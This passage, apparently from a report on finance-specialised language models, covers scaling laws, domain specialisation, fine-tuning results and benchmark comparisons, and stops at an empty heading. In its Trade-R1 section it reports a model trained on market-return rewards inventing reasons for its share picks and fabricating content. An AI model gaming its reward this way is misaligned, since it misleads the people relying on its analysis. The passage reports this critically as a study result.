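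The formula also treats every token the same, whether it comes from a football forum or an annual report, and predicts the loss on text like the training text. It therefore can't show whether Bloomberg's half-financial mixture was wise. When the Chinchilla team repeated some of the experiments on computer code alone, the best balance between model size and amount of training text hardly changed, but the loss was far lower than on web pages. A finance developer can probably use the same balance, but not the predicted loss.

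Training methods have also improved since 2022. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published pre-training losses for the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code, and argued that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluator METR that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

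Under a fixed Chinchilla formula, progress would slow if compute grew steadily, because each doubling reduces loss by less than the one before. OpenAI avoided this slowdown either because its compute grew much faster than before or because better data and methods changed the formula's constants. If better data and methods were the reason, a firm that pre-trains a finance model from scratch has to match them as well as the compute.

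Finally, the formula covers only pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning happens later and can have a very large effect. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pre-training losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

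Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models have improved 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole when the loss of their base models is held constant (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). So about half of the recent progress among these models seems to come from outside pre-training. That is encouraging for a firm that wants to adapt an open-weight model, because it can add post-training without paying for a larger model. But frontier laboratories can also add post-training, and they start from a lower loss.

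### Specialising at equal compute

The Chinchilla law does not cover what happens when a developer uses a fixed amount of compute on one field instead of many. Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (*The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, 2025) tested this in Brazil by continuing to pre-train Qwen2.5, a general open-weight model, at 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They expected specialisation to matter less as models grew, because a large model should have room for both general and specialised knowledge.

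Their text came from Portuguese web pages, which are scarce in open training sets. A small classifier scored the text for legal, medical and accounting content. It was trained on GPT-4o's ratings from 0 to 5, much as Dragon LLM's filter for financial text was trained on a larger model's labels. Filtering by score left 8.4 billion tokens for each field, out of 58 billion in the whole collection. Every model trained on 58.7 billion tokens, so models of the same size used equal compute. The general models went through the whole collection once, and each specialist went through its own field's text seven times.

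The tests were Brazil's bar exam, its exam for doctors who trained abroad and its accountancy exam, all from 2023 and 2024. The researchers scored each question as 1 divided by the probability the model gave to the correct letter, so lower is better. A probability of 50 per cent scores 2, and 25 per cent scores 4. This score reveals improvements too small to change the number of right answers.

The specialists outperformed the general models in all three fields at every size. On the bar exam, the 14-billion-parameter specialist reached its best score after 12.6 billion tokens. The general model of the same size took about 54 billion to reach its best score, which was lower. The specialist used 4.3 times less compute, compared with only 1.6 times less at 1.5 billion parameters. After 12.6 billion tokens, the specialist had trained on all its legal text one and a half times, while the general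 model had probably trained on less than 2 billion tokens of it. The larger model evidently needed fewer repetitions to learn the same material.

The result is the opposite of what the researchers expected, but it needs several qualifications:

- The compute covers only the extra training. Alibaba had already paid for Qwen2.5's general pre-training, which both kinds of model inherited.
- The general models reached their best scores near the end of the budget, so they might have kept improving with more text.
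- The researchers picked each model's best moment by its score on the same exam that they used to compare the models. A developer has to decide when to stop without seeing the exam.
- The figure of 4.3 is for law, the only field with plenty of clearly relevant pages. To get enough accounting text, the researchers had to accept pages rated as low as 1 out of 5. Accounting is the closest of the three fields to finance, so the best evidence comes from a field that is less like it.

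Specialisation also reduced the models' breadth. The general models did better on recent Portuguese exams in other subjects, which suggests that the specialists' advantage didn't come simply from cleaner text. However, the larger specialists did better than the general models on English exam questions from MMLU. They had reached their best legal scores early in training, which left less time for them to lose abilities that Qwen2.5 already had.

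Malaquias Junior and colleagues also cite a much larger effect in programming. After further training on 500 billion tokens of code, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama matched the general 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on coding tests. On this evidence, specialisation had the same effect as a tenfold increase in size. But the training used more code than all the financial text Bloomberg had, and extra text in one field doesn't always help. Versions of the legal model SaulLM with 54 and 141 billion parameters, trained on 540 billion legal tokens, generally performed better, but some tasks got worse with scale.

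### How much a small model gets from company filings

The closest experiment in finance is much smaller. In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, Jesse Ponnock of Johns Hopkins University continued training the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on 400 million tokens of SEC filings. The filings were ten years of annual reports, quarterly reports and proxy statements (the documents shareholders receive before a vote) from 1,000 companies. Each run took less than ten hours on one processor.

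Most of the improvement in predicting filings came within the first 200 million tokens, and the curves began to flatten at around 250 million. Ponnock attributes this to companies reusing the same headings, phrases and warnings every year, a pattern that a model already trained on English soon learns. The loss on Wikipedia text changed by only about 0.01, so the models forgot almost nothing.

More filings would keep reducing the loss despite the flattening, but each equal improvement would take more text than the last. Ponnock found that the loss roughly followed a power law, loss = a × D^(−b), where D is the amount of text and b is small. Under this law, every doubling of the text reduces the loss by the same proportion. If b were 0.01 (an invented value), each doubling would cut the loss by 0.7 per cent. Going from 200 to 400 million tokens would then help as much as going from 100 to 200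 million, but would take twice as many extra tokens.

A small model seems to get most of the easy gains from a few hundred million tokens of filings, far fewer than the 100 billion that Chen and colleagues consider typical for pre-training. Ponnock estimates that models of 32 or 70 billion parameters would need several billion tokens for a similar relative improvement, but this extrapolates from two small model sizes. Ponnock also measured only text prediction and did not test whether a lower loss on filings leads to better answers about them. The tables were removed from the filings because they were hard to convert to clean text, so the models could not learn from the part of a report that contains most of the figures.

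### When splitting into specialists starts to pay

A comparison that starts from a ready-made base model leaves out the computation used for its general training. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Apple, includes it. The researchers trained one model on a mixture of all subjects, then made 16 copies and trained each copy further on one field. They got the fields by sorting a large web collection into 16 groups of similar documents. A small program compares a question's opening words with the groups and sends the question to the matching copy.

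Their scaling law extends the Chinchilla formula to two kinds of text, D tokens of the mixture and D_k tokens from field k:

L = E₀ + E_Δ + A / (D_k^α₁ + c × D^α₂) + B / N^κ

E_Δ = E_p × 1 / (1 + (N / N_s)^γ₁) × 1 / (1 + (D_k / D_s)^γ₂)

The size penalty works as before. In the text penalty, both kinds of text reduce the loss, but at different rates. The new term, E_Δ, is the extra loss a general model has because it must cover every field at once. It shrinks only if the model gets larger or trains on more text from the field itself. For a model of size N_s trained only on the mixture, E_Δ is half of E_p, and after D_s tokens of the field's own text it falls to a quarter of E_p. Seto and colleagues fitted the law to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and it predicted the losses of a 2.7-billion-parameter model with an average error of 0.012.

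Suppose a developer can train on 16 billion more tokens. They can train one model on a mixture of all fields, which improves it in every field, or make 16 copies and train each on 1 billion tokens from its own field. Splitting is better once a token from a field lowers the loss in that field more than 16 times as much as a token of the mixture does. Early in training it is worse, because the model is still learning grammar and common words, which it can learn from any text.

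Larger models should split after a larger share of their training. In the extended law, a larger model has a smaller E_Δ, so it loses less by covering all the fields at once and gains less from splitting. It can probably also keep learning from the mixture for longer. Seto and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same total compute and used the law to choose when to split. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture for 340 of about 720 billion tokens, or 47 per cent, and the 2.7-billion-parameter model for 220 of about 350 billion, or 63 per cent. At the smaller size, each specialist then read only about 24 billion tokens from its own field, almost exactly the amount of financial text Amazon used for FinPythia.

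The next table shows how well the 1.3-billion-parameter models predicted specialised text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss L, and lower is better. The last column converts the difference back into loss.

| Text | One general model | Best-matching specialist | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal documents | 5.76 | 4.85 | 0.17 |
| Scientific papers | 11.01 | 9.92 | 0.10 |
| Computer code | 3.74 | 3.42 | 0.09 |
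| Medical papers | 7.90 | 7.25 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics problems | 8.14 | 7.81 | 0.04 |

On legal text, specialising lowered the loss by as much as the 200-fold increase in compute in the worked example, without using any extra training compute. The comparison favours specialisation, though, because a small model has much more loss to remove. The Chinchilla constants give a model with 1.3 billion parameters a size penalty of about 0.32, more than three times BloombergGPT's.

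On eight general question-answering tests, splitting raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points. The 2.7-billion-parameter specialists scored 65.6 per cent, against 65.1 for a single 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute. Each question uses only one specialist, so answering takes less compute than with the larger model, but storing all 16 means storing 43 billion parameters.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues found that specialisation saved more compute as models grew, while Seto and colleagues found that larger models should specialise later. The results are compatible because Malaquias Junior's team started from a base model that had finished its general training and so had probably reached the stage where more specialised text is worthwhile. Their compute ratio also measures how quickly a model reaches its best score, and the specialist's lead on the bar exam did not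 clearly widen with size.

A bank that adapts an open-weight model is in much the same position as the Brazilian team. It also needs a model for one field instead of 16, and Seto and colleagues write that a developer with a single target should keep training on it for as long as there is data. The bank is therefore more likely to be limited by the supply of good financial text than by the splitting point. A bank that pre-trains from scratch also has to pay for the general stage, which is longer for larger models. Apple's specialist models had at most 2.7 billion parameters, so the splitting point for a model as large as BloombergGPT is unknown.

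### Why facts compete and skills don't

Seto and colleagues explain the trade-off with an experiment on invented phone books. Each book contained 80,000 entries, each matching a random six-letter name to a random 22-digit number. They trained a tiny model, with 12.9 million parameters, on two books together for part of the time, then made two copies and trained each on one book for the rest. They then measured how many numbers the copies could recall.

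When the two books were identical, training on both together for longer was always better. When the books shared half their entries or none, and total training was short, recall was best if joint training took up 20 to 40 per cent of the total. With longer joint training, recall fell towards zero. When total training was doubled, ending joint training early was enough for perfect recall.

Random numbers have no pattern to learn, so a model has to store every digit. Twenty-two random digits take about 73 bits, and two books with no shared entries take about 11.7 million bits, or nearly one bit per model parameter. Every entry therefore takes up space that other entries could use. Some joint training still helped, probably because both books use the same format, six letters followed by 22 digits. A model has to learn this format before it can store anything useful, and training on either book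 helps it do so.

The same pattern appeared in real text. Seto and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on pairs of fields, and a longer stage of training on both fields together mostly raised the loss when the fields were very different and lowered it when they were similar.

Financial work requires both memorised facts and general skills. A model has to memorise the 12-character code that identifies each bond, since knowing one code is little help with the next. But it can learn to calculate percentage growth from population figures or football attendances as well as from revenue. This distinction fits BloombergGPT's lead over its rivals on stock tickers and GPT-4's lead over BloombergGPT in calculations. It also suggests that a specialist's advantage on facts will shrink as general models grow, because larger models can store more facts, including bond codes.

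### Code and mathematics in the training mixture

If calculation is a shared skill, developers need to know which text teaches it best. Many believe that computer code improves general reasoning, and it typically makes up 10 to 30 per cent of a general model's pre-training text. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this by removing one kind of text at a time from a collection of 10 trillion tokens. They used proportionally more of everything else to keep the total number of training tokens the same, then trained new models from scratch and compared them with models trained on the full mixture.

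The researchers separated pure code, meaning programs without comments or explanation, from mixed code and text, which includes notebooks, tutorials and worked answers to problems in fields such as finance and science. Earlier studies had usually combined the two. The researchers removed only the pure code, so every model was still trained on the mixed text.

Pure code made the models much better at programming, as expected, but lowered their scores on mathematical tests by 14 per cent overall. The drop was mostly on hard problems, such as olympiad questions, with little effect on school word problems. Mathematical text improved scores in competitive programming by up to 37 per cent but lowered scores on tests of reasoning about code by up to 17 per cent. Under a fixed training budget, then, adding one kind of text leaves less room for another, even when both seem to involve careful logical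 thinking.

Two earlier studies reached more favourable conclusions about code, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. In 2024, Ma and colleagues found that a mixture of code and text improved logical, scientific and legal reasoning. In 2025, Aryabumi and colleagues got the best overall results when about a quarter of the training text was code, though performance on knowledge tasks fell sharply when the share passed three-quarters. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit in such studies came from the explanations around the code. This is plausible and fits another of their results. When they replaced some mathematical text with an equal amount of problems worked step by step, scores on hard problems rose substantially and programming scores fell by only about 1 per cent.

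Developers who want a model to do numerical work in finance should probably look for text that shows the calculations. A news story might state that a manufacturer's revenue rose 15 per cent, while a textbook or an annotated spreadsheet would show the subtraction and division and explain why the earlier year's figure is the denominator. Much of BloombergGPT's financial web text was probably more like the news story. A model trained on such text learns which figures tend to appear together but gets little practice at calculating them.

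The effect of training text also depends on the type of calculation. Most questions about tables in company reports need only a few steps of arithmetic, like the school word problems on which pure code made little difference. Pricing an option is closer to the hard mathematics, where the choice of training text had a much greater effect. Zhao and colleagues did not remove financial text as a category, so they did not measure whether financial news displaces mathematics as pure code does. If it does, a developer who fills half the mixture with news may improve the model's knowledge of companies but weaken its ability to calculate.

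## Whether financial fine-tuning improves reasoning or only familiar tasks

Financial fine-tuning reliably raises scores on tasks that resemble the training examples, but whether it does more is disputed. Sceptics think the model learns answer formats, labelling conventions and some facts, but gets no better at multi-step analysis. If they are right, a specialised model can score well on the usual tests and still fail at much of an analyst's work.

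Public training sets contain thousands of questions like the one about the invented manufacturer's revenue growth, which takes only two steps. An analyst might instead ask whether the accounts support management's claim that higher sales improved the profit margin. To answer, the model has to find the costs for both years, calculate two margins, compare them and consider what else might have changed. Mistakes also accumulate, so a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will answer only 53 per cent of six-step questions correctly (0.9⁶).

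Many comparisons are hard to interpret because of the age of the base models. Fin-R1 and Alibaba Cloud's DianJin-R1-7B both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Alibaba has since released two newer generations, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. If Fin-R1 loses to Qwen3-8B, its older base may be the reason, so comparing it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is fairer.

### Choice questions and open answers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *BizCompass* for two finance-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. Their benchmark has 14,855 questions on business subjects, and they used the finance part. A program can mark the choice questions. GPT-4o scored the answers to questions about tables and the general written answers.

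| Question type | Llama 3 8B | Tuned on Sujet-Finance-Instruct-177k | Tuned on Finance-Instruct-500k |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct choice (%) | 38.89 | 51.23 | 37.96 |
| Several correct choices (%) | 14.55 | 26.97 | 11.21 |
| Questions about tables (score) | 3.24 | 3.28 | 3.11 |
| General written answers (score) | 2.77 | 2.79 | 2.56 |

Fine-tuning on the first dataset added about 12 points on both kinds of choice question and almost nothing elsewhere. Written answers had plenty of room to improve, since the strongest models in the benchmark averaged about 4.9 on the finance questions that GPT-4o marked. Hao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved recall and pattern recognition but not deeper reasoning. Some of the gain may also come from learning how to answer a choice question, which would equally support the sceptics.

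The second dataset made the model worse on all four types, and its quality is a likely reason. Hayrapetyan and colleagues built one of their training sets from Finance-Instruct-500k and kept only 4,475 examples, less than 1 per cent of it. One filter removed questions that might lack the information needed to answer them, which cut the set from 68,312 examples to 20,764. Training on confident answers to questions about missing tables teaches a model to make up figures.

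Hao and colleagues chose the sampling settings that suited the original Llama model best, which may have slightly favoured it in the comparison. They also used only two datasets and one 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what a careful developer could achieve with a newer one.

The same study also complicates the case for general models. Across the models Hao and colleagues tested, scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, were only weakly related to scores on applied business tasks, so being good at mathematics evidently doesn't make a model equally good at business analysis.

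### Finding mistakes in financial documents

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an analyst's daily work. It used 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese, from after February 2025, including research reports, contracts and prospectuses. GPT-4o inserted mistakes based on examples from experts, and 4,123 errors remained after five experts checked the results.

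Some errors need only general knowledge to spot, such as the date 30 February. Others need financial knowledge, such as a price-to-earnings ratio labelled as price-to-book. The hardest need reasoning across the document, as when the text reports 10.9 per cent growth in passenger numbers and a later table shows 5.7 per cent. To score, a model must quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

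| Model | F1, all errors | F1, reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (base of the next two) | 9.85 | 3.79 |
| Fin-R1 | 3.19 | 0.95 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 15.81 | 8.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, written reasoning switched off | 17.44 | 8.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.99 | 27.96 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 23.31 | 13.71 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.15 | 29.10 |
| GPT-4o | 48.34 | 38.00 |
| People | 63.63 | 57.89 |

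The finance models DianJin-R1-7B and Fin-R1 both scored far below Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but the Qwen3 models are a generation newer. Compared with the base model they share, DianJin-R1-7B gained six points overall and more than doubled a very low score on reasoning errors, while Fin-R1 lost almost seven points overall. Fin-R1 found only 0.55 per cent of the reasoning errors, so it may have failed to do the task in the required form at all. Its reinforcement learning rewarded it for reaching a single answer, which is poor preparation for listing every mistake in a long document.

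Changing the base model mattered much more than financial training. Moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3-8B with written reasoning turned off added about as much as DianJin's training did, and turning reasoning on added another 22.5 points. The version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored almost 17 points below the original, and He and colleagues suspect that the training damaged abilities the model already had.

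Fine-tuning on the task itself raised Qwen3-14B's F1 from 43.15 to 53.85, above GPT-4o's. The training examples were created with the same procedure, but without the final expert check. The comparison is clean because the base model is the same, and some of the gains look like better reasoning. On contradictions about time, which can require comparing distant passages, F1 rose from 46.07 to 67.32.

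However, the training and test errors came from the same generator, so the model could have learned what sort of mistake GPT-4o tends to insert. F1 rose from 2.13 to 26.42 on "ambiguous expressions", a category that depends heavily on the annotators' idea of ambiguity. It rose by less than four points on conflicts between contract clauses, which take careful reading to find. Scores on five other kinds of financial task moved by about two points or less in either direction, so the training did little harm elsewhere, but the new skill didn't carry over to those tasks.

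### Familiar formulas with new numbers

A model can also do well on a public test because it has already trained on the answers. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by filling each of 290 question templates, covering 58 financial topics, with random numbers ten times to produce 2,900 questions. One template concerns compound interest. With $10,000 at 5 per cent for three years, the answer is 10,000 × 1.05³ = $11,576.25, and it changes with the numbers. A program calculates every step, so the researchers can check a model's working as well as its final answer.

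The main measure, ChainEval, gives 90 per cent of the weight to how well the model's steps match the program's and 10 per cent to the final answer.

| Model | Final answers right (%) | ChainEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.66 | 65.34 |
| GPT-5 | 82.03 | 66.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.17 | 65.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.97 | 51.22 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 65.41 | 60.35 |
| Fin-R1 | 52.76 | 58.14 |
| DianJin-R1 | 37.69 | 51.95 |
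| Qwen3 8B | 32.28 | 43.32 |

Xie and colleagues cite Fin-R1's near-frontier ChainEval score as evidence that targeted fine-tuning can make up for a model's smaller size. But Fin-R1's base model scored higher on both ChainEval and final-answer accuracy. On these figures, financial training lowered final-answer accuracy by almost 13 points for Fin-R1 and almost 28 for DianJin-R1.

Those losses are probably overstated, because the test limited each response to 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which writes long reasoning before it answers, answered only 29 per cent of the questions correctly, while DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 84 per cent correctly. Qwen3 8B, another reasoning model, did about half as well as the older Qwen2.5. The reasoning models probably often ran out of tokens. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 also learned to reason at length, so the limit may have hurt them more than their base model.

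The marking is also lenient, since any number within 5 per cent of the correct one counts as right. In the compound interest example, a model that did not compound the interest would answer $11,500, which is less than 1 per cent off, and would be marked correct. The test is good at catching large calculation errors but can miss a wrong formula.

### The transfer gap

The widely used public tests also separate models poorly. *FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on three of them (FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA) with scores on its own 3,993 questions. One group of questions resembles professional exams, mainly the CFA programme. Another covers options trading and technical analysis, the study of price charts. A model's transfer gap is the drop from its score on the public tests to its score on a new group.

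| Model | Public tests | Exam questions | Trading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 (7B) | 85.7 | 56.5 | 52.1 |
| Fin-o1-8B | 85.4 | 57.8 | 55.0 |
| Fino1-8B | 79.7 | 46.6 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.1 | 68.9 | 67.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 85.6 | 57.5 | 58.9 |

Fin-R1 was slightly ahead of Qwen3-8B on the public tests but 12 points behind on exam questions and 15 behind on trading. Anyone choosing between them by the public scores would have picked the weaker model. Fin-R1's accuracy on the exam questions also fell from 69.7 per cent at Level 1, which tests basic knowledge, to 38.9 per cent at Level 2, where several questions depend on one long case. The real CFA exam offers three choices per question, so random guessing would score about 33 per cent.

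Financial training does not explain the whole gap, since Mistral Small, a general model with more than three times as many parameters as Fin-R1, had nearly the same exam gap. Weak models of both kinds do well on the public tests because those tests are easy, familiar from training or both. Stanishevskii and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions, collected from public sources, may also have been in models' training data.

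The comparison doesn't include Qwen2.5-7B, so it can't show whether Fin-R1's training widened the gap or the base model already had it. It does show that a high FinQA score is almost no evidence of ability on harder financial questions.

### A 4-billion-parameter model that learned to use its tools

The best evidence that financial fine-tuning can improve reasoning comes from a task in which the model has to plan its own steps. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used rLLM, its open-source software for reinforcement learning, to train Qwen3-4B as an agent that answers questions about companies' annual reports. The agent can look up tables, query them in SQL and use a calculator.

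rLLM's *Projects* page reports that the trained model answered 59.7 per cent of the questions in a test by Snorkel AI, a company that sells training data. The untrained Qwen3-235B answered 51.4 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.6 per cent. The two Qwen models belong to the same generation, so an outdated base doesn't distort the result. The project's dataset has 5,110 question-and-answer pairs about 207 companies, according to rLLM.

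In one study, training changed how a small model worked more than what it knew about finance. Snorkel AI's *How Tool Discipline Let a 4B Model Outsmart a 235B Giant* (2026) explains that large general models reason well but invent column names, ignore conditions in the question and write queries that return nonsense. The small model learned to look at a table before querying it, check the data and try again after a failure. Training only on single-table questions gave the best internal score, 66.3 per cent, against 61.6 per cent when the team mixed in questions that combined several tables. Each run cost less than $500.

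The model learned more than an answer format, since a habit such as checking column names also helps on questions it has never seen. According to the talk page from AI Engineer (2026), a conference, training roughly doubled the 4B model's score, so it must have started at around 30 per cent. That was more than 20 points below its larger relative, which it outscored after training.

The conference page lists 290 questions for the main test. If the published scores come from those, the lead over Qwen3-235B is about 24 questions, or eight percentage points, and chance could produce a gap of up to about that size between two equally good models. The difference in model size is also slightly less impressive than it looks, because Qwen3-235B uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token. As in Bridgewater's study, the team did not train the larger model in the same way, and careful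 use of tools would probably help that model too. The test does show that a few hundred dollars of training can improve multi-step work with financial data, provided the model practises that work during training.

### Why fine-tuning can lower financial ability

A model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so adjusting them to make one answer more likely also affects other answers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not penalize these side effects, so a finance model can lose knowledge of finance as well as of other subjects.

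Hayrapetyan and colleagues, from the same company as the FINESSE-Bench team, tested the effect of financial fine-tuning in September 2026, using 778 FINESSE-Bench questions plus FinQA questions. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning made two recent models worse, even though the training data included questions based on CFA textbooks and was therefore close to the test in subject matter.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distilled fine-tuning |
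|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.2 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.5 | 73.5 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 84.2 | not reported | 85.2 |

Self-distillation adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. A frozen copy of that model acts as the teacher, and training minimises a weighted sum:

loss = 0.2 × (error on the wanted answer) + 0.8 × (distance from the teacher's predictions)

Suppose the target token is "15", and the original model gives it a probability of 60 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes that probability towards 100 per cent. With the usual measure of distance, the combined loss is lowest at 68 per cent (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60). The model still learns to prefer the target token, but it keeps most of its original uncertainty, so its parameters need to change much less. Hayrapetyan and colleagues took the idea from research by Guy Kaplan and others, who argue that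 fine-tuning makes a model forget because new facts interfere with related facts it has already learned.

Merging repairs the damage after training by averaging each parameter of the original and fine-tuned models. If a parameter was 0.40 before training and 0.50 after, the merged model uses 0.45. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B scored 73.1, and merging raised the score to 76.1, slightly above the original model's 75.2. Merging adds almost no compute, because it needs no further training and the merged model is no larger.

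Reinforcement learning worked without this protection. On questions whose answers a program could check, it raised Qwen3-1.7B from 56 to 59 per cent and Qwen3-4B from 61 to 64. One plausible reason is that the model learns from its own answers, so training doesn't force it to imitate another model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning added little after self-distillation, raising Gemma's score by 0.4 points, or three questions.

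With 778 questions, chance can move a score by about three points either way, so none of these differences is reliable alone. The pattern is more convincing, because ordinary fine-tuning lowered both models' scores and self-distillation raised all three. Each model was compared with its own starting point, so differences between generations don't affect these results. A careful developer can avoid the loss and add one to three points, which is less than the difference between one generation of small models and the next.

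### Market returns as a training signal

Share returns are easy to check, but they are a noisy reward for reinforcement learning because good analysis often loses money and bad analysis often makes it. Suppose good reasoning adds half a percentage point to a share's return over ten days, while ordinary price movements have a standard deviation of 6 points. If a well-reasoned answer and a poorly reasoned one recommend different shares, the well-reasoned answer earns the higher reward only about 52 per cent of the time.

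In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on this signal. The model read daily news about Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025 and chose shares to buy. Its reward was how much its picks beat the market index over the next ten days. The researchers then tested it on July to October 2025, in China and in the United States, where it had not trained. Another language model scored how well the evidence supported the reasoning and the choice, from 0 to 1.

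| Model | Return, China (%) | Reasoning score, China | Return, US (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9 | – | 10.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.9 | 0.82 | 20.2 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 32.6 | 0.90 | 16.9 |
| Trained on returns only | 37.6 | 0.44 | 12.6 |
| Returns plus a fixed reasoning bonus | 39.4 | 0.96 | 11.4 |
| Returns scaled by reasoning | 37.8 | 0.97 | 15.3 |

When trained on returns alone, the model earned more in China, but its reasoning score halved and the proportion of made-up content rose from 2 to 23 per cent. It had apparently learned which kinds of shares had been rising and then invented reasons for buying them. This did not help in the US, where it earned less than the untrained model.

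Sun and colleagues tried to fix this by making the reward depend on the reasoning score s as well as the return r:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive, and r × (2 − s) if it is not

The training reward depended on both the return and the quality of the reasoning, scored as s. A 4 per cent gain received a reward of 5.6 with good reasoning (s = 0.9) but only 2.4 with poor reasoning (s = 0.1), while a 4 per cent loss received a penalty of 4.4 with good reasoning and 7.6 with poor reasoning. This reward restored the reasoning score, but some improvement was inevitable because the training rewarded what the judge measured. In the US, the untrained model still earned more than all three trained versions, though its lead over the best of them was smaller than the variation between training runs.

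Four months is a very short test, and the returns look less impressive after adjusting for risk. In China, the index had a Sharpe ratio of 3.31, higher than any model's. The experiment is good evidence that a reward based on market returns can teach a model to stop reasoning while its profits rise, but weak evidence on whether language models can pick shares.

A language model judge can also be misled. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, continued training eight Qwen models on German medical text. They tracked accuracy on medical exam questions and how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's written answers. The judge's preferences reached 90 per cent of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion. Clarity, helpfulness and engagement improved early, but factual accuracy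 kept rising until the end. The difference in timing narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and no study cited here repeats the test in finance. The result is still a good reason to check a finance model's facts separately from its style.

### Specialised and frontier models on current tests

Ant Group's open-weight Ling-3.0-flash-Fin is the newest prominent finance model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ant Group's Free Finance AI Model Lands on the Efficiency Frontier* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 24 on its Finance and Accounting Index and 23 on its general Intelligence Index. The two indexes use different tests, so the one-point difference doesn't measure what the financial training added. Measuring that would require comparing the model with the general model Ant Group started from.

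24/7 Wall St. also reads too much into the "efficiency frontier". Artificial Analysis placed the model there for its general intelligence relative to the number of parameters it uses at a time, not for its performance in finance. Its strength for its size matters to a bank that wants to run it on its own machines. However, a score of 24 doesn't support the article's implication that the model can replace the paid models banks use. A test of multi-step work, such as Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark, would be more informative.

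FINESSE-Bench, from May 2026, directly compares finance models with general ones, although its finance models are all small. The best of them, Fin-o1-8B, scored 57.8 on the exam questions, against 87.8 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus and 87.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On trading questions it scored 55.0, against 85.0 for Kimi K2.5, the best general model.

Size explains less of these gaps than one might expect. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model only slightly larger than Fin-o1-8B, scored 76.3 on exam questions and 72.8 on trading, closing about 60 per cent of the gap between Fin-o1-8B and the best models. A bank wanting a small model would have done much better with a recent general one than with any finance model in the test.

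GPT-5.4 scored 73.8 on the exam questions, below both Qwen3.5-9B and its predecessor, GPT-5.2, which scored 86.0. The test's fixed prompt or medium reasoning setting may explain such a large drop between versions, so a firm should test frontier models on its own questions before assuming the latest is best.

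## How quickly a specialised model is overtaken

A specialised model keeps the general ability its base model had when adaptation began, while general models continue to change. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 within 19 weeks, between December 2025 and April 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. Each release can shrink a finance model's lead, so the value of financial training depends on how long the lead lasts and how much it costs to renew.

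### BloombergGPT's calendar and cost

Wu and colleagues report that the newest financial documents in BloombergGPT's training data date from 31 July 2022. The final training run took 53 days, and the paper came out on 30 March 2023. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 on 14 March, and that general model beat BloombergGPT on most of the public tests they shared. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, within weeks of Bloomberg's data cut-off.

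The final training run took up less than a quarter of the time between the end of Bloomberg's training data and GPT-4's release. The rest was presumably spent on data preparation, earlier attempts and testing. Even if the final run had taken no time, the paper would have come out only about five weeks before GPT-4.

Two published estimates of the training cost are close only by coincidence. The $2.67 million from Liu and colleagues covers only the final run, about 0.65 million processor hours at Amazon's price of about $4.10 an hour. An earlier paper on FinGPT by Yang, Liu and Wang (2023) used Bloomberg's whole budget of 1.3 million hours at $2.30 an hour and got about $3 million. At $4.10 an hour, the whole budget would have cost $5.3 million. Neither estimate includes salaries or data, and both use cloud list prices, which may not be what Bloomberg paid.

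### Thomson Reuters' three-month cycle

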